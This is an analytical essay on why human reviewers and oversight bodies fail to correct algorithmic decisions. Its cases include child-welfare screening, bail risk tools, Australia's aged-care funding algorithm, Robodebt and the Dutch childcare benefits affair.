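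The workers also resisted many of the tool's mistakes. When it showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of the reports, compared with around 30% of other reports displaying scores in that range. The investigations supported these choices. Social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

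Workers were less successful when the tool overstated the risk. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it because of the fault. So they followed the label less often when it was wrong, but still investigated most of those families. Some of the families may have needed a visit anyway, because the score was only one of the things workers had to consider. Below the highest scores, workers showed no clear sign of noticing overstated risk.

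One possible reason for this imbalance is that workers had to persuade a supervisor before closing a mandatory report, but needed no such approval to add an investigation that the tool hadn't suggested. Wrongly closing a report might also have left a child in danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records in a separate system that still held the correct information. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. New staff who have only worked with a score might do worse, as one would expect from Zerilli and colleagues' earlier account of fading skills. The study covers the tool's first 17 months, so the experienced workers had little time to lose their skills.

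The researchers judged the workers partly by how closely their decisions matched the corrected score, which is only a prediction. Workers who read the records the tool used would tend to agree with the corrected score even if they never suspected the displayed one. The workers do not seem to have discovered the fault, though De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the tool had displayed its inputs. Good reviewers can therefore protect many families while the agency remains unaware that its software is faulty.

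### Judges who override a better predictor

Disagreeing with a tool helps only if the official is right more often than the tool in those cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in pretrial release decisions, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm rates the risk that each defendant will miss court or be arrested again and recommends release or detention. The judge then decides.

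These judges weren't deferential. They overrode 18% of recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The city had used such tools since the mid-2000s, so years of exposure to algorithmic advice don't inevitably wear down resistance to it. The advice still affected the judges' decisions. The share of defendants released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

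To see whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared two rates for each judge:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M(judge) is the share of defendants released by a judge who then missed court or were arrested again. M(algorithm) is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with those it rated safest. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again, while 12 of the algorithm's 80 would have done so. The rates are 17.5% and 15%, so ΔM, the difference between them, is 2.5 percentage points. Because both release 80 people, ΔM measures how well the judge chose whom to release, not how lenient or strict the judge was.

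M(algorithm) is hard to calculate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers used the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases roughly at random, so that different judges see similar defendants. If a judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, the behavior of those released therefore approximates that of the whole group. Where no judge was lenient enough, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

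Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. If that applied evenly to the roughly 31,400 defendants who were released, about 750 more people missed court or were rearrested. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

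The better judges didn't override the algorithm more often than their colleagues, or for noticeably different kinds of defendant, so an agency couldn't have identified them from override rates alone. They seem to have been better at using facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to memorable cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

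In their 2024 guide, Zerilli and colleagues recommend effectively barring people from interfering with a system that clearly outperforms them. Barring judges in this city from overriding the algorithm would have reduced misconduct, but it would also have stopped the judges whose overrides improved on it. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many such judges there were, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them reliably.

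The finding also depends on the task. Bail judges have the difficult task of predicting behaviour, and in this city they usually decided from a short report before the hearing began. An official checking a benefit debt may be able to settle the question with a payslip. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly involved tasks like this, where a person could find the right answer. Research on reluctance to use algorithms has mostly involved predictions about human behaviour. A benefits official probably has more to contribute than a bail judge, and so does more harm by failing to check.

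### Recommendations as protection from blame

People may also follow a tool because it protects them, as the survey of Canadian judges and lawyers suggested. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article on the research, explains that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the algorithm's prediction stayed the same, so the judges weren't simply learning more about the defendant's risk.

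Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release. In their guide, Zerilli and colleagues likewise warn that using an algorithm does not prove that an official trusts it, and add that some officials trust an algorithm without using it.

Elections can also change judges' incentives to defer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election in competitive partisan contests became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra deference did little to protect the public, although more defendants presumably spent time in jail.

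Voters are likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but almost never about a detained defendant who would have behaved well if released, because nobody can identify one. Judges under scrutiny therefore have an incentive to detain defendants, and a recommendation to detain gives them a respectable reason to do so.

### What reduces over-reliance, and what it costs

Making people answer for their decisions is one of the older remedies. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on automated cockpits in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and they consider this finding important for elected officials such as judges. In the election study, however, public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more without making their decisions more accurate. Accountability probably helps when it covers errors in both directions. If the invented benefits agency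 praised officials for the money they recovered, closer supervision would encourage them to confirm debts. To encourage checking, the agency would also have to count the wrong debts they let through, which means paying someone to find them.

Selten and colleagues gave some officers a simple reason for each recommendation, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. They found no significant effect on trust, though a larger experiment might have detected a small one. More trust isn't necessarily the right aim. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025) that explanations should help people decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, and that whether they do so depends on the person,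 the task and the organisation.

Warnings are easy to give, and Zerilli and colleagues' guide reports some early evidence that they help. In simulated trials, telling judges that a criminal risk tool was relatively inaccurate seemed to counteract some automation bias. But a general warning may make people reject good advice along with bad. The childcare benefits scandal was in effect a public warning about algorithms, and Dutch civil servants responded by discounting an algorithm's score more than an identical score from consultants. That doesn't show that they got better at spotting errors. A specific warning, such as "this tool can't distinguish redundancy pay from wages", should do less harm because the official then knows what to look for.

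A stronger option is cognitive forcing, which means designing the software so that people have to think. The benefits agency could disable the "confirm" button until the official had opened the payslip and typed in the gross pay. According to the guide, cognitive forcing is a way to reduce over-reliance, but people tend to like a system less the more attention it requires. If the extra steps took three minutes for each of the agency's 10,000 flags, they would also add 500 hours of work a year. Unless the agency paid for those hours, its officials would be under more time pressure, which De-Arteaga and colleagues list among the possible causes of over-reliance.

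The agency could go further and ask officials to record their own decision before they see the tool's. The tool then can't influence their first judgement, but it can still change their final one, as happened with the pathologists who abandoned correct estimates. Deciding first might also make selective adherence worse, because someone who has just committed to an answer may welcome a tool that agrees and look for reasons to dismiss one that doesn't. The main advantage may be the record of both answers, which lets the agency investigate cases where they differ.

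Most of this evidence concerns scores and recommendations, which an official can accept or reject. Having officials decide before they see the algorithm's output wouldn't suit a summary written by a language model, because they would have to read the whole file, which the summary was meant to avoid. The Dutch results date from 2020 and 2021, before most office workers had used such models, and may understate how readily officials would trust one now.

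Across these studies, people's reliance on a tool varied with what they already believed, what they could check and what they would be blamed for. An official at the benefits agency might reject a doubtful flag against a claimant who seems honest but confirm an equally doubtful one against a claimant who seems evasive. The same official might check flags carefully for most of the year, then stop when managers set a debt recovery target.

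## Attitude, incentive or rule: four cases of review that did not correct the system

Officials may leave a debt in place because they trust the tool, because they have a recovery target to meet, or because their instructions forbid them to cancel debts. The record looks the same in all three cases. It helps to check first whether the official was allowed to change the output, because one who wasn't will confirm it whatever they believe. If they were allowed, the next thing to check is what effort or penalty disagreeing would have involved. Misplaced trust is the most likely explanation only when the official had the evidence, could have challenged the output with little effort or risk, and still let it stand.

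### Assessors who may not correct the result

Australia's home-care algorithm is part of a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessor interviews an older person, using whichever of 11 clinical tests apply, and types in the answers. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority in the queue. A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision. Funding ranges from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, and the Hindustan Times reports that a one-level error costs between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

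Two people check the result, as in decision support, but neither may change the funding level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), which it released under freedom of information law, include talking points from October 2025, just before the new rules took effect. Officials planned to tell assessment organisations that an assessor who recommended ongoing home support must accept the funding level the algorithm returned. Assessors could override it only to recommend something else, such as residential care or an end-of-life programme.

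The software still had an override function, which prompted users to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers, whom it pays under contract. It promised to be "supportive and educational" about this, but an assessor who misunderstood the ban would still have had good reason not to use the function.

Officials cited rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets criteria for each funding level, as the basis for the ban on overrides. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the ban appeared in a user guide and that rule 81-10 didn't mention overriding. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a rule that prescribes the result doesn't also need to forbid changing it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth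 Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He added that the department hadn't understood the legal framework it was supposed to create and "may still not" understand key parts of the one it did create, Orange City Life reported.

Many assessors don't believe the algorithm, so the attitudinal problem can't explain why they confirm its results. Liao notes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had said assessors would be able to override the algorithm, but the department removed this power before the launch. A Senate inquiry heard that the decision was made in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asked at the same hearing what the point of the assessors was if they couldn't override the algorithm.

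### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Some of its criticisms concern the people who work with the algorithm. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that the department hadn't checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. One complaint came from a family facing a wait of ten to eleven months, whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs.

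The report also called the IAT a "technological black box". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing documents show that a year earlier an official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers of the calculation, which cover what a person can do and how well existing help meets their needs. A third layer adjusts for complicating factors with regression equations, which the Rules left out. Both descriptions are fair, because someone who had the equations could test them, but an assessor or a family couldn't work out how a particular set of answers had led to level 3. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but wasn't yet sure that experts could use it to reproduce results.

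The investigation established that the people best placed to notice a mistake by the algorithm couldn't correct it, which is a serious fault even if mistakes are rare. As EconoTimes points out, the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong.

Requests for internal review offer some indirect evidence. An older person has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a result. Liao counts 989 requests under the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, on an opposition MP's website, says the 989 came in the first five months. If so, requests rose roughly fourteenfold, from about 14 a month to about 198, and the widely quoted "nearly sixfold" increase compares five months with twelve.

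By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of these requests. It upheld the original result in 92 and changed or set it aside in 132. People withdrew another 215, and 102 had no legal standing. The published breakdown doesn't explain the remaining 65. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the 224 results they ruled on. That share is high, but it isn't the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, and some changes may have corrected an answer that the assessor typed in wrongly. It is also worrying that more than half of the finalised requests ended without a ruling on whether the funding level was right.

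### The case for a fixed answer

The government defends the ban mainly on grounds of consistency, most fully in the Senate debate recorded in Hansard's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026). Senator Nita Green said that under the previous programme, assessors had approved about 20 to 25% of packages nationally at level 4, but as many as 60% in some parts of the country. She argued that people with similar needs got different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them.

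Greens Senator Penny Allman-Payne replied that people in one place may have greater needs. She is right that the comparison doesn't prove unfairness, though differences in need would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. A better test would be to send two assessors separately to the same people and compare their conclusions.

An algorithm also guarantees the same result only for the same answers, and two assessors can still describe one person differently. An assessor who can't change the level, but has learned which answers raise it, may be tempted to exaggerate a client's difficulties. This would bring back the inconsistency in a form much harder for the department to detect.

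The department also estimated that allowing overrides would be expensive and would lengthen waiting times by about five months. If the budget is fixed, larger packages for some people do mean a longer wait for others. But if assessors raised and lowered funding equally often, overrides would add little to the total. The department presumably expects them mostly to raise it, either because assessors are too generous or because the algorithm sets levels too low. Allman-Payne took the estimate as support for her view that the tool exists to reduce the cost of care. Without a clinical test of the algorithm, neither side can show which explanation is right.

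The opposition's bill would let assessors depart from the result, require decision notices to explain how the algorithm was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 the right to a new assessment. It passed the Senate on 2 July 2026, although Labor, the governing party, opposed it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). To become law, it also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

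The government prefers a narrower solution. It expects that from January 2027 assessors will be able to refer exceptional cases to the department, which could then adjust the result. The Ombudsman doubted this would be enough and recommended letting delegates substitute their own decision whenever a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. A Senate committee has since called for a law allowing human intervention at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

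The planned route would at least allow someone to correct a mistake. However, that person would probably never have met the client, and the assessor who had met them would need to do extra work to refer the case. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. With a queue that long, assessors might refer only the most shocking results and let other wrong ones through.

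### Officials who could disagree

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. A clerk at the job centre asked each person the questions and entered the answers, and the software assigned a profile. Unlike the Australian assessors, Polish clerks could change the result, but they rarely did. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019.

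Clerks may have accepted the profiles because they trusted them, but they may also have done so to save time when the queue was long or to avoid questions from a strict manager. Disagreement was also unusually hard to defend, because nothing in a jobseeker's file proves that they belong in the second profile rather than the third. A benefit debt is easier to challenge, since a payslip can prove it wrong. A clerk who changed a profile would have relied on their own impression of the person, and if that person then failed to find work, the clerk's judgement would have looked worse than the software's.

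In Spain's VioGén system, police officers answer questions about a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner, and the software estimates her risk of being attacked again. Officers can raise the risk level but usually leave it as it is. Fear of blame should work differently here, by encouraging them to raise it, since the worst outcome is the murder of a woman whom the police had classed as low risk. In Allegheny County, call workers did add investigations that their tool hadn't suggested. If Spanish officers seldom raise the risk level, they may trust the score, they may expect an official score to protect them if something goes wrong, or they may know that their station has too few officers to protect anyone else. These explanations call for very different responses, and counting how often officers change the score can't distinguish between them.

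The UK Home Office's visa streaming tool influenced officials at an earlier stage. It rated applications red, amber or green, partly on the basis of nationality, until the department withdrew it in 2020 in response to a legal challenge. A rating like this can affect how thoroughly an official checks an application. Suppose 10% of red applications and 10% of green ones contain a serious flaw, but officials search the red group more thoroughly and find 80% of its flaws, compared with 30% in the green group. They'll refuse eight red applications in 100 and three green ones. The red group will look nearly three times as risky, although serious flaws are equally common in both. This can happen even if officials don't trust the rating, as long as they follow instructions about where to spend their time. Each refusal will still be justified by a real flaw in the file.

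### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police advised a local safety group on whether supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, should attend a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. The group barred them. The force's evidence included an account of an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable first told MPs that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

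No rule required the police to accept what Copilot wrote, and checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the error within a minute. Misplaced trust therefore plausibly explains why the first person to use the text accepted it. Selective adherence may also have played a part, since anyone who already considered the visiting supporters dangerous would have had less reason to question a match that seemed to confirm that view.

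The people who read the assessment later were in a different position. If the chief constable didn't know that Copilot had supplied the match, other readers probably didn't either. They were trusting a colleague's work, and a warning about AI wouldn't have helped because they didn't know it applied. This problem arises more easily with generated text than with a score, because a false sentence pasted into a police report looks like the rest of the report, whereas a benefits official can see that "overpayment identified" came from the tool.

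### How organisations produce agreement

Time targets can lead officials to agree with the system without anyone intending it. Suppose officials at the invented benefits agency work seven and a half hours a day and must close 45 flags, at ten minutes each. Cancelling a debt takes an extra 15 minutes because the official has to write to the claimant and correct the record. If 4% of flags are wrong, an official will see about two wrong ones a day. An official who cancels both will finish three flags short of the target. Managers who see only the number of closed flags will conclude that an official who confirms everything is the better worker.

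Requiring officials to explain disagreement with a tool more fully than agreement also discourages them from disagreeing, whether they must write three pages to cancel a debt or, as with the IAT's override, only give a reason. An agency needs to know why its staff reject a tool's output, but it could also ask for a reason when they agree. Officials would soon learn a stock phrase for this, so the agency could instead ask for the fact in the file that best supports the decision, which is harder to give without thinking.

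Fear of blame can favour confirming a debt, much as it can favour detaining a defendant. The agency's database shows which official wrongly cancelled a debt, but a claimant who complains about a wrongly confirmed debt will probably blame the agency rather than the official. An official who fears blame could therefore confirm nearly every debt while completely distrusting the tool.

Mandatory software also removes the evidence needed to improve it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations that it would monitor the algorithm's outcomes. But if every assessor must accept the result, the recorded level will always match the algorithm's, however many assessors think it is wrong. The department would learn about mistakes mainly from people who complained, and older people with dementia or no family nearby are probably among the least likely to complain.

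### Whether "attitude" blames the wrong people

One could object that focusing on attitudes means blaming individuals for a problem their employers created. In the Australian case, The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accused the department of forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then holding them responsible for those mistakes. Sending such assessors on a course about automation bias would be useless and insulting. The objection also applies to the invented agency, where wanting to meet a target of 45 flags a day doesn't make an official complacent.

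But the people who run organisations also have beliefs about their software, and these beliefs influence how much checking they allow. A manager who is convinced that a tool is accurate will see overrides as errors to reduce. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's earlier report, *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), is subtitled "Why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions". In the IAT's case, the people in charge may have been the ones whose trust was misplaced.

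The department's own documents give this idea some support. It had prepared for the question of how anyone would know that the algorithm was right once assessors lost their discretion. The department's answer was that the algorithm drew on data from over 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor it. A large number of assessments is useful for building an algorithm, but it doesn't show that the algorithm gives the right answer. The assessments came from a trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, but not the model built from it. Taylor Fry said that it was prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding, and that whether the system was good enough to replace a human decision-maker was outside the review's scope. Some of the trial's tests had very few participants. Under 3% of people took those for incontinence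 and depression, probably because most didn't meet the criteria.

As further evidence, the department told the Ombudsman that over 200,000 assessments in 2024-25 had informed changes to the algorithm, according to EconoTimes. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The department was not necessarily complacent. In the Senate debate, the bill's sponsor called the removal of the override a budget decision, and a department that wanted to control spending might have removed it without believing that the algorithm was especially accurate. Officials may also have preferred consistent mistakes to inconsistent ones. The same uncertainty arises with individual reviewers, and it could be resolved in much the same way, by looking at what the department's leaders knew about the algorithm's accuracy when they made the decision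 and whether they tried to find out more.

### Which remedy fits which cause

Training and warnings can help only when the problem is what reviewers believe, and even then the evidence that they work is modest. When the cause is an incentive or a rule, it needs changes that reviewers can't make themselves.

| Why the reviewer agreed | What would point to this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rule forbade any change | Reviewers object to results that they then confirm | A legal power to substitute a decision, held by someone who has seen the evidence |
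| Disagreeing took too long | Corrections fall when workloads rise | Time allowances that count a correction as extra work |
| Disagreeing was risky | Reviewers reject more outputs when asked anonymously | The same demand for reasons either way, and checks on wrongly confirmed cases |
| The reviewer believed the output | Reviewers leave contrary evidence unopened although they have time and permission | Hiding the output until the reviewer has looked at the file, and warnings about specific weaknesses |
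| Nobody knew that software had produced it | Readers can't say where a claim came from | Labels on generated text and a source for each factual claim |

An agency may need several of these remedies at once, and one may be useless without another. Polish clerks already had the power to override the system, which Australian assessors want, and it changed little. If Australia restores that power but keeps monitoring only the assessors who use it, they may behave like the Polish clerks.

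The attitudinal problem could also affect these assessors for the first time. Those who started work after November 2025 have never chosen a funding level themselves, and may assume that the algorithm's choice is better than their own. The department could prepare now by asking assessors to record their own choice of level before they see the algorithm's. This wouldn't require a new law, because the algorithm's result would still apply. It would keep the assessors in practice and show the department which kinds of client they think the algorithm gets wrong.

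## When oversight bodies accept the agency's account

Oversight bodies can also trust software too readily, even though they rarely see it. An ombudsman investigating the invented benefits agency would probably never watch an official deal with a flag. The agency would describe its tool, supply figures and say that an official reviews every claim before a letter goes out. If the ombudsman repeated this account in a published report, readers would reasonably assume that somebody independent had checked it.

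An oversight body shows the attitudinal problem when it could test whether a system is sound, or whether staff really review its output, but accepts the agency's assurance instead. A body may also accept the agency's account because it lacks the legal power to demand records or the expertise to understand them, or because the agency hides the ones that matter. New powers, better-trained staff and penalties for concealment could help in those cases, but they would make little difference to a body that already has what it needs and doesn't use it. Robodebt involved limited powers, concealment and misplaced trust, and later inquiries uncovered enough detail to tell them apart.

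### How Robodebt turned annual wages into debts

Robodebt was a scheme to find people who had under-reported their earnings to Australia's Department of Human Services. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme used annual figures from the tax office. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the department then invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported, and demanded repayment if they failed to.

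Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year. She then loses her job, claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other 13, and correctly reports no earnings. Assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, which is simpler than the real income test.

Averaged earnings = (13 × 2,000) ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Alleged overpayment = 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400 a fortnight

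Alleged debt = 13 × 400 = A$5,200

She owes nothing. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people who claim benefits have irregular work. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If she had claimed while she was working and reported only half her wages, the averaged figure would have matched her reports exactly.

The department also treated a failure to reply as proof of a debt. When it trialled the process on 2,600 people in 2015, about 60% didn't respond when it tried to contact them. It later disclosed that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called this a 20% error rate. The true rate was probably higher, because the 80% presumably included people who never replied and whose debts nobody had checked.

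The scheme recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The government had budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings but, after refunding the debts based on averaging, ended up with about A$406 million in savings and A$971 million in costs. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging broke social security law. Two months later, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax office income couldn't satisfy a decision-maker that she owed a debt, according to the Ombudsman's description of the orders, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021) reproduces.

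### What the Ombudsman asked in 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had investigated Robodebt almost three years earlier. The office had received 241 complaints about these debts in the months around the end of 2016, according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman*. Acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn's report, published in April 2017, identified problems with usability, transparency, communication, planning and testing (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017). Human Services agreed to implement all eight of its recommendations. The defects were real, but fixing them made it easier for people to use a system whose central calculation was unlawful.

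The Ombudsman's investigators did ask about the law. A royal commission later investigated what happened, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a summary of its report. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that using averaged income to raise debts would be inconsistent with the legislation. When Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017, they didn't mention this advice, although they knew the investigation covered legal requirements. Two days later, a colleague asked one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice for another opinion. The new opinion supported averaging as a last resort. The royal commission found that this opinion was wrong and that pressure from the colleague had influenced it.

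On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging, and the department withheld the 2014 advice from its reply. Human Services had separately handed over a 2015 ministerial briefing that referred to changing the law. The investigators noticed the reference and asked again. On 1 March they received both opinions, with a false explanation that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. Social Services also held back its 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that the scheme was essentially the same.

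The Ombudsman's office sent out a draft report nine days later. The draft's questions about legality disappeared from the final version, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) adds that the royal commission heard Human Services officials "effectively co-wrote" the report, and that one of them readily admitted trying to influence it. Agencies often comment on drafts, which is a sensible way to correct wrong dates or figures, but it is much riskier to let them soften conclusions about their own conduct.

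### Deceived, underpowered or too trusting

In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former Social Services official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, but it didn't have enough admissible evidence to refer her for prosecution. It cleared another official whom the royal commission had also criticised over the Ombudsman's investigation.

The Ombudsman's powers were limited, but the office didn't use all of them. It could have issued a formal notice compelling a department to produce documents, with penalties for refusing, but it sent requests that carried no penalty. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* quotes the royal commission's view that the office had assumed public servants would follow their code of conduct. The office lacked the Auditor-General's power to search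 an agency's computer systems directly, and such a search might have found the missing instructions.

The office didn't need technical expertise to understand averaging, which only required dividing by 26. The royal commission remarked that it "did not take a genius" to see that averaging would often give the wrong answer. The legality of averaging was harder to judge, but the office could have paid for an outside legal opinion. It didn't, and it didn't recommend that anyone else get one. The Canberra Times reports that the royal commission called this a failure to confront a fundamental issue in the investigation.

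Trust only partly explains why Glenn's office accepted the departments' account. Glenn told the royal commission that he had doubted their legal advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal. He resembles an official who suspects that a debt is wrong but confirms it anyway. But his office had seen both legal opinions by 1 March, and it let the department with the most to lose explain away the contradiction between them. This resembles the strong form of automation bias. The departments deserve most of the blame, but the office could have discovered the truth by insisting on one more document.

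The head of Social Services wrote to the Ombudsman that Robodebt complied with the law, without knowing about the 2014 legal advice or asking whether any such advice existed. The Ombudsman gave this letter substantial weight and printed it as an appendix to the report. Both departments then cited the report, including the letter, in the scheme's defence, so Social Services was in effect using its own untested assurance as independent evidence. Even The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017), a critical article, said that the system was capable of assessing debts correctly. The royal commission concluded that the Ombudsman's report had given Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy".

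The Ombudsman's office returned to Robodebt in 2018 to check whether the departments had followed its eight recommendations. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that he was pleased with their significant progress. Less than eight months later, the Federal Court made its orders in Amato's case. A follow-up can be accurate and still miss the main problem, because it repeats any omissions in the first investigation.

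Human review also gave false reassurance. After the criticism of early 2017, the minister for Human Services had the department add a manual step before the software calculated a debt by averaging. This could have helped if staff had looked for payslips or telephoned employers. But a conscientious official instructed to average the annual figure would have arrived at the same unlawful debt as the software.

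The government has since tried to make departments more cooperative. A bill introduced in 2024 gave public servants a legal duty to help the Ombudsman and gave the office remote access to their records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the royal commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman told the Senate committee that he didn't expect to use remote access routinely, and had earlier suggested using it when an agency seemed to be acting in bad faith. That makes sense for a small office, but investigators won't use a power reserved for bad faith on agencies that nobody suspects. Occasional searches in ordinary investigations would help with those agencies.

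### Tribunal decisions that changed one debt at a time

People could challenge a Robodebt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, two days before the Ombudsman's draft went out, the tribunal decided in one case that averaging was unlawful because it provided too little evidence of a debt. The tribunal was right, but the government continued to rely on averaging alone for more than two and a half years.

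Human Services neither appealed nor stopped averaging. Its manager of appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct. The Canberra Times explains that the department could carry on because the tribunal's first-tier decisions were not public, whereas an appeal would have taken the dispute to the second tier and made it public. Even if one person in a hundred had appealed and won, the department could still have collected 99% of the debts.

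The tribunal had the evidence, rejected the agency's calculation and gave the right remedy to the person who asked for one. The failure came afterwards, when nobody with authority over the whole scheme acted on the tribunal's reasoning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-tier social security decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, and bringing important ones to senior officials' attention. Publication is probably the stronger measure, because it lets the next claimant, an ombudsman or a journalist use a decision that the department would prefer to ignore.

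### Dutch courts and the all-or-nothing rule

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, judges could overturn the tax authority's decisions. The benefit covered part of the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. For years the tax authority read the law as requiring parents to return the whole benefit if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €10,000, a mother who could prove only €1,500 of her €2,000 share would have to repay the full €10,000.

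The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed a more proportionate approach. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the courts in December 2020. The lower courts and the Council then each published a study of their role in the affair. The Council concluded that it had kept to the strict reading for too long, and its chair apologised. Lower-court judges described cases in which they had thought the outcome unjust but had followed the Council's rulings.

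This was mainly a failure of legal interpretation rather than of trust in software. The tax authority used its risk model to help choose which families to investigate. If a case later reached court, a judge examined whether the parent had the right receipts. As with the visa applications that the Home Office sorted by colour, each decision could look justified on its own file even if the authority had selected the files unfairly. In some cases the tax authority also gave judges incomplete files, and a judge who assumed it had sent everything relevant had little reason to look for more.

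The Dutch National Ombudsman did better than the courts. In August 2017, the same year as Glenn's investigation, he reported on more than 200 families whose benefits the tax authority had stopped. He found that the authority had treated them unfairly and called for compensation, but he could only recommend it, and most of the families waited years for the money.

### Computers that English courts presumed to be right

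Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this was burdensome and often pointless, and Parliament abolished the requirement. Criminal courts then went back to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

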